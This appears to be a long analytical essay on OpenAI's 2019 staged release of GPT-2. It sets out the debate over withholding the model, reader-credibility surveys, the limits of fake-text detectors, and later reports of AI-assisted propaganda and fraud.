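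Some of this support came from people close to the decision. OpenAI thanked Crootof and Dafoe for commenting on drafts of the announcement, and Crootof thanked Brundage and Clark for conversations that informed her article. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found more support for ethical review before publication among those who knew more about AI safety or gave it higher priority.

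In early March 2019 the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other groups working on AI, held a dinner with OpenAI to try out such reviews. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish inventions such as a program that finds flaws in software. Many remarked that it is easier to prevent misuse when designing a project than after finishing it. In an informal survey of 20 AI researchers afterwards, Leibowicz and colleagues found sizeable support for openness in almost all cases, for review before publication, and for sharing within trusted groups. But the researchers agreed that any restrictions should follow a standard common to all laboratories.

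## The case against, from researchers and in the press

Most academic language researchers reacted badly to the announcement, and much of what they first wrote about it was mockery. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, asked on Twitter whether people should stop making babies, since every new human could spread fake news. Catherine Olsson, who had worked at OpenAI, asked whether anyone had yet seen a compelling case for releasing the model. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had not seen one, so he tried to write one the day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he gave reasons on both sides and ended by admitting that he did not know the answer.

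Other critics were more confident, but their complaints differed. Some thought the model was too ordinary to be worth withholding, while others thought people working on defences urgently needed it.

### Results that outsiders could not check

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford and an editor of The Gradient, objected on scientific grounds in an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that AI had advanced quickly partly because researchers published working code and models, so others could build on a result without first recreating it. He added that publication also discouraged false claims. Nobody doubted OpenAI's results, but OpenAI had earned that trust with earlier work that others could examine. If its new policy spread, less scrupulous groups could announce results that nobody could verify.

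He had two missing experiments in mind. When Google researchers published the language model BERT in 2018, they ran tests to separate the benefit of its design from that of its size. OpenAI had published no such comparison between GPT-2 and its rivals. It also had not fine-tuned GPT-2 for particular tasks such as summarising or translating, so nobody could compare the model directly with those fine-tuned for the same tasks. Anyone with the weights could have run both experiments.

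Zhang also tried to judge the writing. OpenAI's best-known sample continues an invented news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. He objected that OpenAI had picked the opening as well as the best continuation, and that an absurd opening makes nonsense harder to notice. The sample still contradicts itself. It names the animals after their distinctive horn and then gives them four, and it describes a new discovery as two centuries old. He concluded that a malicious user could not directly use any of the samples. Alec Radford then pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of GPT-2's output. Zhang added a correction conceding that the raw samples were much closer to the hand-picked ones, but he kept his conclusion. The mistake lends some support to his main argument, because it shows how easily a careful reader could misjudge a model from published text alone.

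The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that a unilateral decision like OpenAI's, made by a respected laboratory, "endangers the open publication norms that currently prevail in language understanding research" (quoted in ACM SIGAI, *OpenAI*, 2019).

The claims that attracted attention were about the largest model, and until November only OpenAI and its chosen partners could test them. OpenAI could reply that others were able to check the smallest model's scores. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI thought GPT-2 especially risky and committed to a release date. The delay lasted nine months and had no firm date, but this was still closer to his fallback position than the argument in February suggested.

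### Whether defenders needed the model

Secrecy can also weaken security. Vincent (2019), in *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, reported the argument that open publication matters even more when research could do harm, because it lets other researchers look for faults and devise countermeasures.

Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, led the work on Grover, a model that could both generate and detect fake news. He told Shevlane, "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it." He feared that if adversaries built better generators and researchers had none to study, nobody would have a defence. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), he borrowed threat modelling from computer security, where defenders study the attacks that an adversary might realistically use, and argued that defending against machine-written propaganda requires studying the strongest generator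 available. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which he wrote with Holtzman and other colleagues, supported this with measurements. Given a moderate amount of training data, the best existing detectors distinguished machine-written news from human news with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover reached 92%.

OpenAI offered Zellers's group access to GPT-2, but on terms that he thought made the research impossible. By his account, the group could use only the second or third largest model, through a demonstration, without the weights, and could not change how the program sampled its words. The limit on sampling mattered because human writers occasionally choose unlikely words, while OpenAI's top-k sampling ruled such words out, which made the text easy for a detector to recognise. An adversary with the weights could sample differently, and the group wanted to study that harder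 case.

The samples OpenAI published in May partly met this need, since researchers could train detectors on text from the largest model. But researchers outside the partner groups still could not fine-tune the model as a propagandist might. OpenAI's own staff also lacked evidence. "Cameron", the senior employee in Shevlane's account, recalled being alarmed in April 2019 when a colleague on the policy team pointed out that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. Many more people could have studied the model outside OpenAI than inside it.

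But Zellers's results also weaken the claim that defenders needed GPT-2. He reported that Grover recognised GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on any. The largest Grover model cost about $35,000 to train, so OpenAI's refusal delayed these defenders and cost them money but did not prevent their work. Zellers also thought that both generators wrote too poorly and were too hard to steer to do significant damage. He wanted the research done before much larger models arrived. Shevlane and Dafoe answered the general argument by concluding that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security.

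Zhang relied on a different defence, the scepticism of ordinary readers. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as forged photographs. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, so governments have to restrict materials and knowledge, and a laboratory that merely declines to publish achieves little. Deception loses most of its power over people who know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs, Zhang wrote, because few people then knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave nearly everyone the same ability, and he thought society had come through relatively unharmed because everybody knew about it. He expected text to follow the same course.

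Zelikman replied in the same magazine that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Another weakness of the comparison is that someone who doubts a photograph can ignore it, but someone who knows that a machine may have written some of the comments under an article still cannot tell how many real people hold the opinion. It is also unclear why public awareness requires releasing the weights, since OpenAI's announcement made many people aware of machine-written text without them. Zhang answered that open code reaches people who never read a research blog, and cited a popular website that displays artificial faces and a machine-made portrait that sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars.

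### Whether GPT-2 was ordinary progress

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that OpenAI had anything special to withhold. In a blog post on the "mass hysteria" over GPT-2, Lipton (2019) described the model as the next in a series. Researchers had released two influential language models, ELMo and BERT, in 2018, and by early 2019 a huge share of the work in the field involved such models. In December 2018, a Google group had used the same kind of network to compose piano music, which surprised Lipton by how long it stayed coherent. He thought GPT-2 was good work, but of a kind he would expect within a month or two from any of dozens of equally strong laboratories. OpenAI seemed to presume that its technology was different from everyone else's, and Lipton asked what withholding it achieved if it was not.

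Lipton had considered the danger real since 2015, when he trained a much simpler network to invent product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he thought the danger came from a whole line of research, and that no laboratory could contain it by holding back one model. Another researcher made a similar point in a tweet that Shevlane quotes, saying sarcastically that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had improved on the previous record for predicting the text of Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points.

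Howard agreed that there was no leap in method, but thought that academics who dismissed the model on those grounds had missed the point. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He also argued that the hardest part of developing a technology is often showing that something can be done. He had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for a while, but the wider community paid attention only when OpenAI showed what the models could do. A reader who had published on machine learning in the 1980s and then changed fields similarly told Lipton that he hadn't known programs could now write such long, coherent passages.

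OpenAI had already conceded that others could reproduce the model, and hoped only to gain some time. When another reader pointed this out, Lipton replied that attempting to address an objection is different from answering it convincingly. Later in 2019, other groups tested his estimate that reproducing the model would take a month or two.

Shevlane argues more generally that to justify a staged release, a laboratory has to identify something dangerous that its model can do and other available models cannot. AI research advances through many short papers that each add a little, so few models clearly meet both conditions. The need for novelty also narrows the discussion of risk. A government could use a language model to search and classify people's messages, for example, but BERT was already about as good at such tasks, so withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference to surveillance.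 OpenAI concentrated on the writing of deceptive text instead.

### Who could afford a copy

Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine learning research, told VentureBeat that the decision was counterproductive. She said it hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least access to resources, and did little to stop malicious people, who could copy the model using OpenAI's blog post, its paper and everything else already public.

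Howard estimated that training a copy of GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors (GPUs) one month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters. He assumed that better techniques would offset a longer training run, so a copy would need 80 GPUs for a month. Renting ten servers with eight GPUs each, at about $5,300 per server per month, would cost roughly $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight GPUs and train the model for around $20,000.

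The decision therefore shut out small organisations that could not spend about $100,000. But Howard thought the most likely serious misuse was by a foreign power expanding an existing disinformation campaign, which could easily spend that much. He could see no practical defence except for the people affected to use the same tools to detect the disinformation and push back. He thought large groups had proved better at creating than at destroying, as with Wikipedia and open source software.

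The claim that GPT-2 was cheap to copy is hard to reconcile with the claim that secrecy shut people out. If anyone could afford a copy, withholding the model did poor researchers little harm; otherwise, it also hindered small-time spammers. Anandkumar's objection is strongest if a copy cost too much for a student but not for a well-funded propagandist, which Howard's figures make plausible. Howard also noted that Amazon offered start-ups up to $100,000 in computing credits and that Google provided chips to qualifying research organisations, so the people left out were mainly those without an eligible organisation behind them.

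OpenAI responded by sharing the model with four partner institutions, but all were American, so this did little to help the students Anandkumar had in mind.

### What the press saw and reported

OpenAI briefed selected journalists before it told most other researchers. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, it emailed them information on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. Such embargoes are routine in technology news, but OpenAI also gave a few journalists access to the full model, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. Zellers still held this against OpenAI in July.

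The press covered GPT-2 immediately. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opened with an invented report that Russia had declared war after Donald Trump accidentally fired a missile. The Verge's *OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders* (2019) described GPT-2 as one of the most exciting results of new methods for analysing text. Lee (2019) wrote in the BBC's *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI* that OpenAI's fear of fake news was also an admission that its system's output was unreliable. Howard called The Verge's coverage thoughtful and thorough, and The Next Web judged that most of the reporting had depth.

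In its headline, Wired called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and a Guardian columnist told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The Guardian's news report had a more careful headline: the program "may be too dangerous to release, say creators".

In its announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and said it was not sure that the decision was right. It did not use the phrase "too dangerous", which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described as Wired's interpretation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called a similar headline overwrought. OpenAI explained afterwards that it had not been certain the model was safe, but had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. It said it was more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.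 The Guardian's "may" is fairly close to that position, unlike Wired's headline.

The Next Web blamed both OpenAI and journalists for the exaggerated coverage. OpenAI's email was half about one system and half about the ethics of releasing AI systems in general, and reporters conflated the two. Researchers then argued about the exaggeration and had little energy left for the questions Clark wanted them to discuss, such as how to detect machine-written text. The site paraphrased Anandkumar as being more worried about fake news about AI than about AI-written fake news.

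### The charge of publicity

Many critics thought OpenAI had wanted these headlines. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* reported that researchers accused OpenAI of a media stunt and of stirring up fear and hype. Anandkumar told Clark on Twitter that OpenAI was using the supposed danger as clickbait. Shevlane points out that almost any laboratory in this position would face the same suspicion, because a new and powerful capability brings scientific credit as well as risk. Calling a model unusually dangerous implies that it is unusually capable. University researchers already resented how well companies marketed their papers, which they believed received more than their fair share of citations.

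Lipton thought it likely that OpenAI had organised the coverage, because the main stories appeared at the same time as its blog post. He wrote that OpenAI had drawn attention to weak results before, often by playing up their importance for human safety. His example was a New York Times article about OpenAI's finding that a program given the wrong objective will learn behaviour its makers do not want, a result he thought should surprise nobody. But he considered it plausible that the fake articles had truly worried OpenAI's staff, and thought both sides might be partly right. He also blamed the news business, saying that people look for stories about AI whatever has happened that week, and that overworked journalists can always find one on a famous laboratory's blog.

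OpenAI had a use for attention in 2019. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of later reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, says OpenAI set up a for-profit arm early that year, capped investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, and soon afterwards accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. This gives OpenAI a motive, but it is not evidence that money influenced the decision. OpenAI's staff recalled real worry about the model, but they also called the decision partly symbolic, and it could only work as a symbol if people noticed it. They may have wanted attention for a new publication norm rather than for the company, but other researchers could not tell that from the headlines.

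Clark openly said that OpenAI had sought coverage of the danger. When he compared GPT-2 to a leaky lawn mower, he told 80,000 Hours that journalists thought such flaws got too little coverage, and that OpenAI could give them a way to write about the subject and a "character" who brought it to life. He called this a hypothesis about how to get a better discussion. It fared badly in the first week, because journalists paid more attention to the character than to how AI research should be published. When critics attacked him on Twitter, Clark replied that part of the idea was to have this conversation and find better approaches, including for deciding who should assess a system whose abilities only testing can reveal. Lipton agreed that the public needed a serious discussion of the risks, but thought a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start one.

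Some people approved of the decision but not of how OpenAI announced it. Shevlane quotes a researcher who thought OpenAI was right to hold the larger model back but explained itself in the wrong way and to the wrong audience, the media. Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, discussed the hype charge in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but was more concerned with what the field should learn. He wrote that it "really, really needs to start talking openly" about standards for releasing research. Later that month, the podcast TWIML hosted a live discussion between Askell, Brundage, Anandkumar and other critics, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). The Next Web found it polite and rational, but doubted that the general public would watch an hour of it.

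### Four views of science and society

The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments because they disagreed about what scientists are responsible for. In Shevlane's analysis, staged release assumes that research can directly harm society, and that researchers can and should reduce the harm through what they publish and how they warn people. He found four other views in his interviews and the public reaction, and critics used each one to argue against OpenAI or to justify a different approach.

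Some researchers regard a model as knowledge, and knowledge as beneficial. Shevlane asked a senior researcher at a large company what they would do if they had trained a model they believed would do more harm than good. The researcher could not think of such a case, reasoning that knowledge is a net positive in the end. To someone with this view, OpenAI was suppressing a scientific finding. Shevlane considers a model a tool as well, and objects that even its makers usually cannot interpret the huge array of numbers inside it.

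Other researchers accepted that models could do harm but thought scientists could not prevent it. A professor who also worked for a technology company told Shevlane that even a pen can be used to stab someone in the eye, and that a technology's effects depend on the society that uses it. A doctoral student expected everything he worked on to be harmful, but carried on because he thought someone else would do it if he did not. People who think this way want researchers to explain the technology to governments, and governments to deal with misuse.

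Three researchers at the software company Salesforce developed this view in a 2019 paper, published alongside a comparable language model called CTRL. They estimated that GPT-2 had cost $250,000 to train, well above Howard's figure, while fine-tuning BERT to answer questions cost about $3. They argued that because users can change a published model so cheaply, governance should not focus on the laboratory that trained it. "Robin", of OpenAI's policy team, drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in cost, arguing that few organisations can afford to train such a model, so the laboratory that does has real influence over its use until it publishes the weights.

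A third group considered public attention a harm in itself, because they worried about how the public's reaction might affect science. AI has gone through "winters", periods when funding dried up because progress had not matched the promises, and many researchers try to avoid another by playing down the pace of progress. One researcher compared exaggeration to credit card debt, which the whole industry would eventually have to repay in lost public trust. A doctoral student at Cambridge told Shevlane that researchers have two conversations about the future of AI, a quiet one among themselves and a public one. OpenAI broke with this practice by warning the public that AI was advancing dangerously fast. It considered public attention part of the solution to misuse. Robin thought the warning had to reach beyond AI researchers, who could decide how to publish their work but might not be the people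 to solve the problem.

The last view is that society should take part in the decision. Zellers admitted that his group had decided alone how to share Grover, and suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to publish such models. Salesforce claimed that it had gone beyond self-governance with CTRL by consulting experts at the Partnership on AI, whose work drew on values from across society. Shevlane found that it had consulted only the Partnership's staff, not its member organisations. The staff gave Salesforce a list of questions, such as why it might regret the publication a year later. Salesforce answered them in private, had the staff sign non-disclosure agreements, and told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. The staff did not recommend releasing the model and did not think it was their role to recommend a decision.

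## How much harm the model could do: the evidence

In February 2019, supporters and critics of OpenAI's decision argued mostly from samples of GPT-2's writing. By November, researchers had surveyed readers and tested detectors, and OpenAI had spent months looking for signs of misuse. Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI or from partners that used the model under its sharing agreement. Since 2024, evidence has also accumulated about what propagandists and fraudsters do with stronger models.

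### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, a digital rights campaigner, imagined a propagandist who writes the false opening of a news story and leaves the rest to GPT-2. To test the idea, they gave the 355-million-parameter model, the largest version then public, the first two paragraphs of a May 2019 New York Times report about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. They generated 20 continuations and kept the three most convincing. About 500 people in an online survey read the opening, followed by one of these three texts or the rest of the real article.

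Kreps and McCain report in *Not Your Father’s Bots*, a Foreign Affairs article reprinted by Al Majalla, that 83% of those who read the real article found it credible, compared with 72% for the most credible of the three machine-written texts and 58% for the least credible. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, and readers of the least credible text were about as willing to share it.

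The Cornell researchers showed readers GPT-2's best texts. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the paper in which their work later appeared, they looked for texts that stayed on the subject and had few grammatical mistakes and few wrong names or titles. They rejected one that drifted from North Korea to Easter cake and chocolate chip pancakes. The chosen texts still contained plain errors. One made the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Another gave DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. More than half the readers of each text nevertheless found it credible.

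OpenAI published two sets of figures for this work. When it released the 774-million-parameter model in August 2019, it cited the 72% and the 83% from the July survey. The 72% was the score for the best of three texts from the model that was already public. In the final report in November, Solaiman and colleagues gave about 66% for that same model and about 75% for the two larger ones. The 66% is probably the average of the three texts, which would make the missing third score about 68%. The 75% comes from further surveys in August and September, which used new respondents and texts from the larger models.

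Solaiman and colleagues described the 75% as statistically similar to the score of real New York Times articles. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because only 100 to 125 people read each text, and with groups that small even the gap between 75% and 83% could be chance. The comparison between model sizes is also inexact, because the larger models sometimes had only one sentence of the real article to continue, while the smaller one always had two.

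A spammer who wants thousands of texts will not read 20 texts to pick three, so Kreps and McCain ran another study in which nobody selected the texts by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same article, and a simple program removed advertisements and other unwanted text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and converted the sum, which ranges from 3 to 12, to a credibility score from 1 to 10.

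| Parameters | Mean credibility (1 to 10) | Equivalent average rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 2.97 |

The smallest of the three models did significantly worse than the other two, but the difference between the two largest could have been chance. The full model's advantage was mostly in its best stories. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest model.

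OpenAI said that this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model. The reasoning is sound if the 774-million-parameter model was harmless, or if its release had already caused most of the harm. But a laboratory that compares each stage only with the previous one can approve a series of small gains without judging their total. The study also had no group that read a real article, so the score of 6.91 does not measure how close GPT-2 came to a human journalist.

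The respondents' comments explain why the scores were not lower. Many could not follow a logical thread through the story, and some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it. One reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that believability mattered more to readers than accuracy. This helps explain the small gap between models, since the larger ones improved most in accuracy.

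These surveys tested people who had little reason to suspect that a machine had written the text. In the first survey, respondents answered questions about foreign policy and then read a news story. Hugh Zhang, who relied on public awareness as a defence, could fairly answer that readers would learn to be suspicious, and the surveys cannot settle whether they would.

In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's news stories from real ones, but that reading the generated stories did little to change their views on policy. How credible a story seemed depended partly on whether it suited the reader's party. OpenAI, Brundage's employer, had supplied the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and Kreps paid for the research from her own funds.

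The finding about policy views is reassuring only if propagandists want to change people's minds. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain pointed out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election, was trying to deepen existing attitudes rather than change them. They also feared that large amounts of false news would make people stop listening to any news. A survey in which each person reads one story cannot detect either effect.

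Later work with a better model found stronger persuasive effects. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real foreign propaganda with articles by GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. It measured whether readers agreed with an article's main claim, which is easier to shift than a general opinion of a country. GPT-3 was highly persuasive by this measure. When a person fluent in English improved the instructions or picked the best results, its articles were sometimes as persuasive as the original propaganda.

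### Extremist propaganda and detection

The Middlebury Institute's researchers studied a narrower group of possible users, extremists, and concluded that they could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda mostly consistent with a given ideology. The researchers did not show that any group was doing so, or that such text would win recruits. Existing detectors missed most of the adapted model's output, though the researchers tested only a small sample.

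OpenAI built several detectors of its own. An early one, published in May 2019, did little more than count words and pairs of words. On an equal mix of human text and the full model's output, its accuracy was 93% when the model picked each token from the 40 most probable ones, and 74% when it picked from the whole vocabulary. The best detector, published with the full model in November, was about 95% accurate. It was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it.

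That figure depends on conditions that an adversary can change:

- **Length.** The test texts were about 510 tokens long. Accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words, and many social media posts are shorter.
- **Sampling.** A detector trained only on text drawn from the 40 most probable tokens did no better than guessing on text drawn from the whole vocabulary. Training on more varied text largely solved this problem, but only for the methods that OpenAI had tried.
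- **Fine-tuning.** In a separate test, OpenAI used GPT-2 itself as the detector, by checking how probable it found each text. This method was right 83% to 85% of the time on ordinary output, but only 76% of the time once someone had fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews.

People were not a dependable substitute for detection programs. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which paid online workers did about as well as chance at recognising machine text, while students who had first gone through examples together did much better. Another group built a tool that highlights unexpected words, which raised untrained readers' detection rate from 54% to 72%. The paid workers and students had the most trouble with text drawn from only the most probable tokens, because it contains few of the oddities that people notice, although programs detect this kind of text most easily.

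Even a detector that is right 95% of the time would be hard to use on a real website. Suppose people publish a million posts, and a machine wrote 1% of them. The detector would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts, but it would also wrongly flag 5% of the 990,000 human posts, which is 49,500. About five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI's test did not expose this problem because half of its texts were synthetic.

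| Detector's accuracy | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, for the reason shown in the table. In November it said its own detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and recommended combining such programs with human judgement and metadata, meaning information about a post other than its words. For example, a website can record how quickly someone typed a message or how many accounts share an internet address. Large platforms already used such signals to catch campaigns written by people, so a propagandist who switched to GPT-2 would still have had to evade them.

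Detectors are also more useful for judging accounts than single posts. If the errors fall at random, an honest person who writes 100 posts will get about five flags, while an account run entirely by GPT-2 will get about 95. Middlebury's researchers made a similar point about the detector they tested, which missed most synthetic text but almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flags per hundred posts from the same network would justify suspicion. Counting flags does not help against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts once each, such as the fake public comments that Eric Zelikman worried about.

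### What OpenAI found by watching for misuse

OpenAI sorted possible attackers into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier had little skill or money and might act from ideology or curiosity. Those in the middle tier could program well enough to build a harmful product, such as a tool for spamming websites. The top tier consisted of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state, which security specialists call advanced persistent threats.

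The policy team and its colleagues monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had apparently given some of these people the idea of misusing the model.

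A few people announced plans to misuse the model, and others built programs that connected it to Reddit and to Discord, a chat service. OpenAI saw little immediate danger in these tools. By November, OpenAI had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody seemed to be writing code to do so. One obstacle was that GPT-2 still could not reliably produce convincing standard messages without a person checking them. OpenAI concluded that the two lower tiers were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

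This method could not reveal much about the top tier, which OpenAI considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, because state agencies do not plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say which governments or for what purpose. They left tracking such groups to governments and specialist companies. OpenAI's statement in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" is therefore fairly good evidence about misuse by amateurs, but almost no evidence about misuse by states.

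Solaiman and colleagues also thought the risk of harm might change if language models became easier to use. An app had already let people without technical skill make deepfakes, and they expected that someone would eventually offer an equally simple service for producing text in bulk, though they could not say when. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, let anyone generate fluent text by typing a request.

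### What people have done with stronger models

OpenAI can monitor misuse of its later models much more closely, because they run on its own computers and it can read what suspicious users type. Since 2024 it has published reports on accounts it has banned. Nobody has a similar record for GPT-2, because a developer can't see how people use a model they have downloaded. The reports show only operations that used OpenAI's services and that OpenAI caught, and the company has an interest in how dangerous its products appear.

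Most of the propaganda in these reports reached few people. OpenAI described its first group of covert influence operations in 2024 and found no meaningful increase in their audience as a result of its models. A later OpenAI report (2025) followed up on an operation called Stop News. One of its main accounts on X had 172 followers, and its most popular post had four reposts. The operation's videos had about 255,000 views on YouTube, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone outside the operation had spread them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign from China against American data centres that showed no meaningful reach beyond its own accounts.

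Differences within a single operation are more informative than these totals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes posts that the same people generated in the same batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the popularity of the posting account seemed to matter most. The same report covers a Chinese campaign against dissidents and foreign critics, which employed at least hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts. When one of its members asked ChatGPT to help plan an attack on Japan's prime minister, the model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help.

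Of the influence operations that OpenAI had disrupted by October 2026, it rated a Russian campaign in Latin America highest for impact, at Category 5 on a six-point scale (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superior. They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). But much of what the research centre they invented published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

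An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time relied more on machine-edited prose. Its members invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen publications, one with almost two million Facebook followers. Their mass-produced comments on social media attracted little attention. OpenAI thought both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

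The best evidence on the other side comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian campaign. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared its articles before and after 20 September 2023, when its operators began to use GPT-3. They could date the change because the new articles stopped matching their sources word for word, and because one still carried a note that GPT-3 had written it. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The new articles covered a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey found them as persuasive as the earlier ones.

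To avoid exaggerating the increase, Wack and colleagues compared the new output with a busier earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change. They could not rule out that the operators had made other changes at the same time. DC Weekly had previously copied articles from other sites, which costs even less than generating them. With GPT-3, its operators could take ordinary Fox News articles, or Russian articles in need of translation, and rewrite them with the slant they wanted. These articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. The stories that spread were more than a dozen carefully invented ones, including a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users repeated.

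Machine-written text is now common in fraud. Wang (2025) reports in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* that AI wrote 51% of the spam in a large collection of emails from April 2025, and 14% of the emails that impersonated someone at a company to obtain money or information. The senders used AI mainly to remove mistakes and test different versions of a message, while their tricks stayed much the same. Fewer mistakes may still make a message more convincing and harder to recognise as spam.

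Criminals have also used ChatGPT for long conversations with victims. One group, probably in Cambodia, used it to run a false dating service for Indonesian men. OpenAI thought the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though it relied on what the criminals themselves had typed. Paid advertisements attracted victims, an automated receptionist flirted with them, and human workers then used ChatGPT to translate messages and press for larger payments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another scheme, in which people automated the writing of false résumés to apply for remote jobs.

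Criminals' greater use of AI has not always made them more effective. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, Coker (2026) reports that Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, thinks attackers who rely on AI make many mistakes and show little sign of greater sophistication.

### Whether text was the bottleneck

The fear of GPT-2 rested on the idea that writing was a large part of the cost of deception. Suppose a writer needs ten minutes to produce a fake comment, while someone using GPT-2 needs one minute to read two attempts and keep the better one. The cost of writing falls by 90%. The campaign's total cost falls by only 18% if writing is a fifth of its spending, but by 72% if writing is four fifths, which may make a campaign that was too expensive worthwhile.

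The influence operations of 2024 to 2026 look more like the first case. Their organisers spent much of their effort on accounts, advertisements, false institutions and contacts with editors, which largely determined who saw the material. Romance fraud is closer to the second, because it takes many hours of personal conversation, often in a language the criminal does not speak. DC Weekly falls between the two. Its operators evidently wanted more rewritten articles than they had been producing, but those articles did not make its false stories spread.

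None of these cases involved GPT-2, and most of what the offenders asked for was beyond it. They wanted translations, text in a particular tone, replies to a victim's latest message and reports to a superior. GPT-2 was better suited to short comments, product reviews and filler for websites. If much better models brought most propagandists only modest gains, GPT-2 would probably have brought them less. The inference is weaker for spammers, who need quantity more than quality.

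Murero (2026), in *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, reviewed research from the first three years after ChatGPT's launch and warned against concluding too much from a lack of documented harm. She found good evidence that AI helps people produce manipulative content, but little that they have used it extensively to automate whole campaigns. She argued that covert and gradual effects are hard to measure, so researchers may be missing some of them. Her caution is reasonable for elections or public trust, but it applies less to GPT-2, because anyone who wanted to misuse such a model soon had better ones available.

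### What evidence would decide the point

The 2019 studies measured how readers rated finished texts, but the danger of GPT-2 depended at least as much on how much work it would save. Researchers could have measured this directly by asking two groups, one with GPT-2 and one without, to write several hundred varied comments on a harmless local issue, and recording the time each group took. Independent readers would then have judged the comments without knowing which group wrote them. OpenAI could have run this test before February 2019, since it required only the model and some paid participants.

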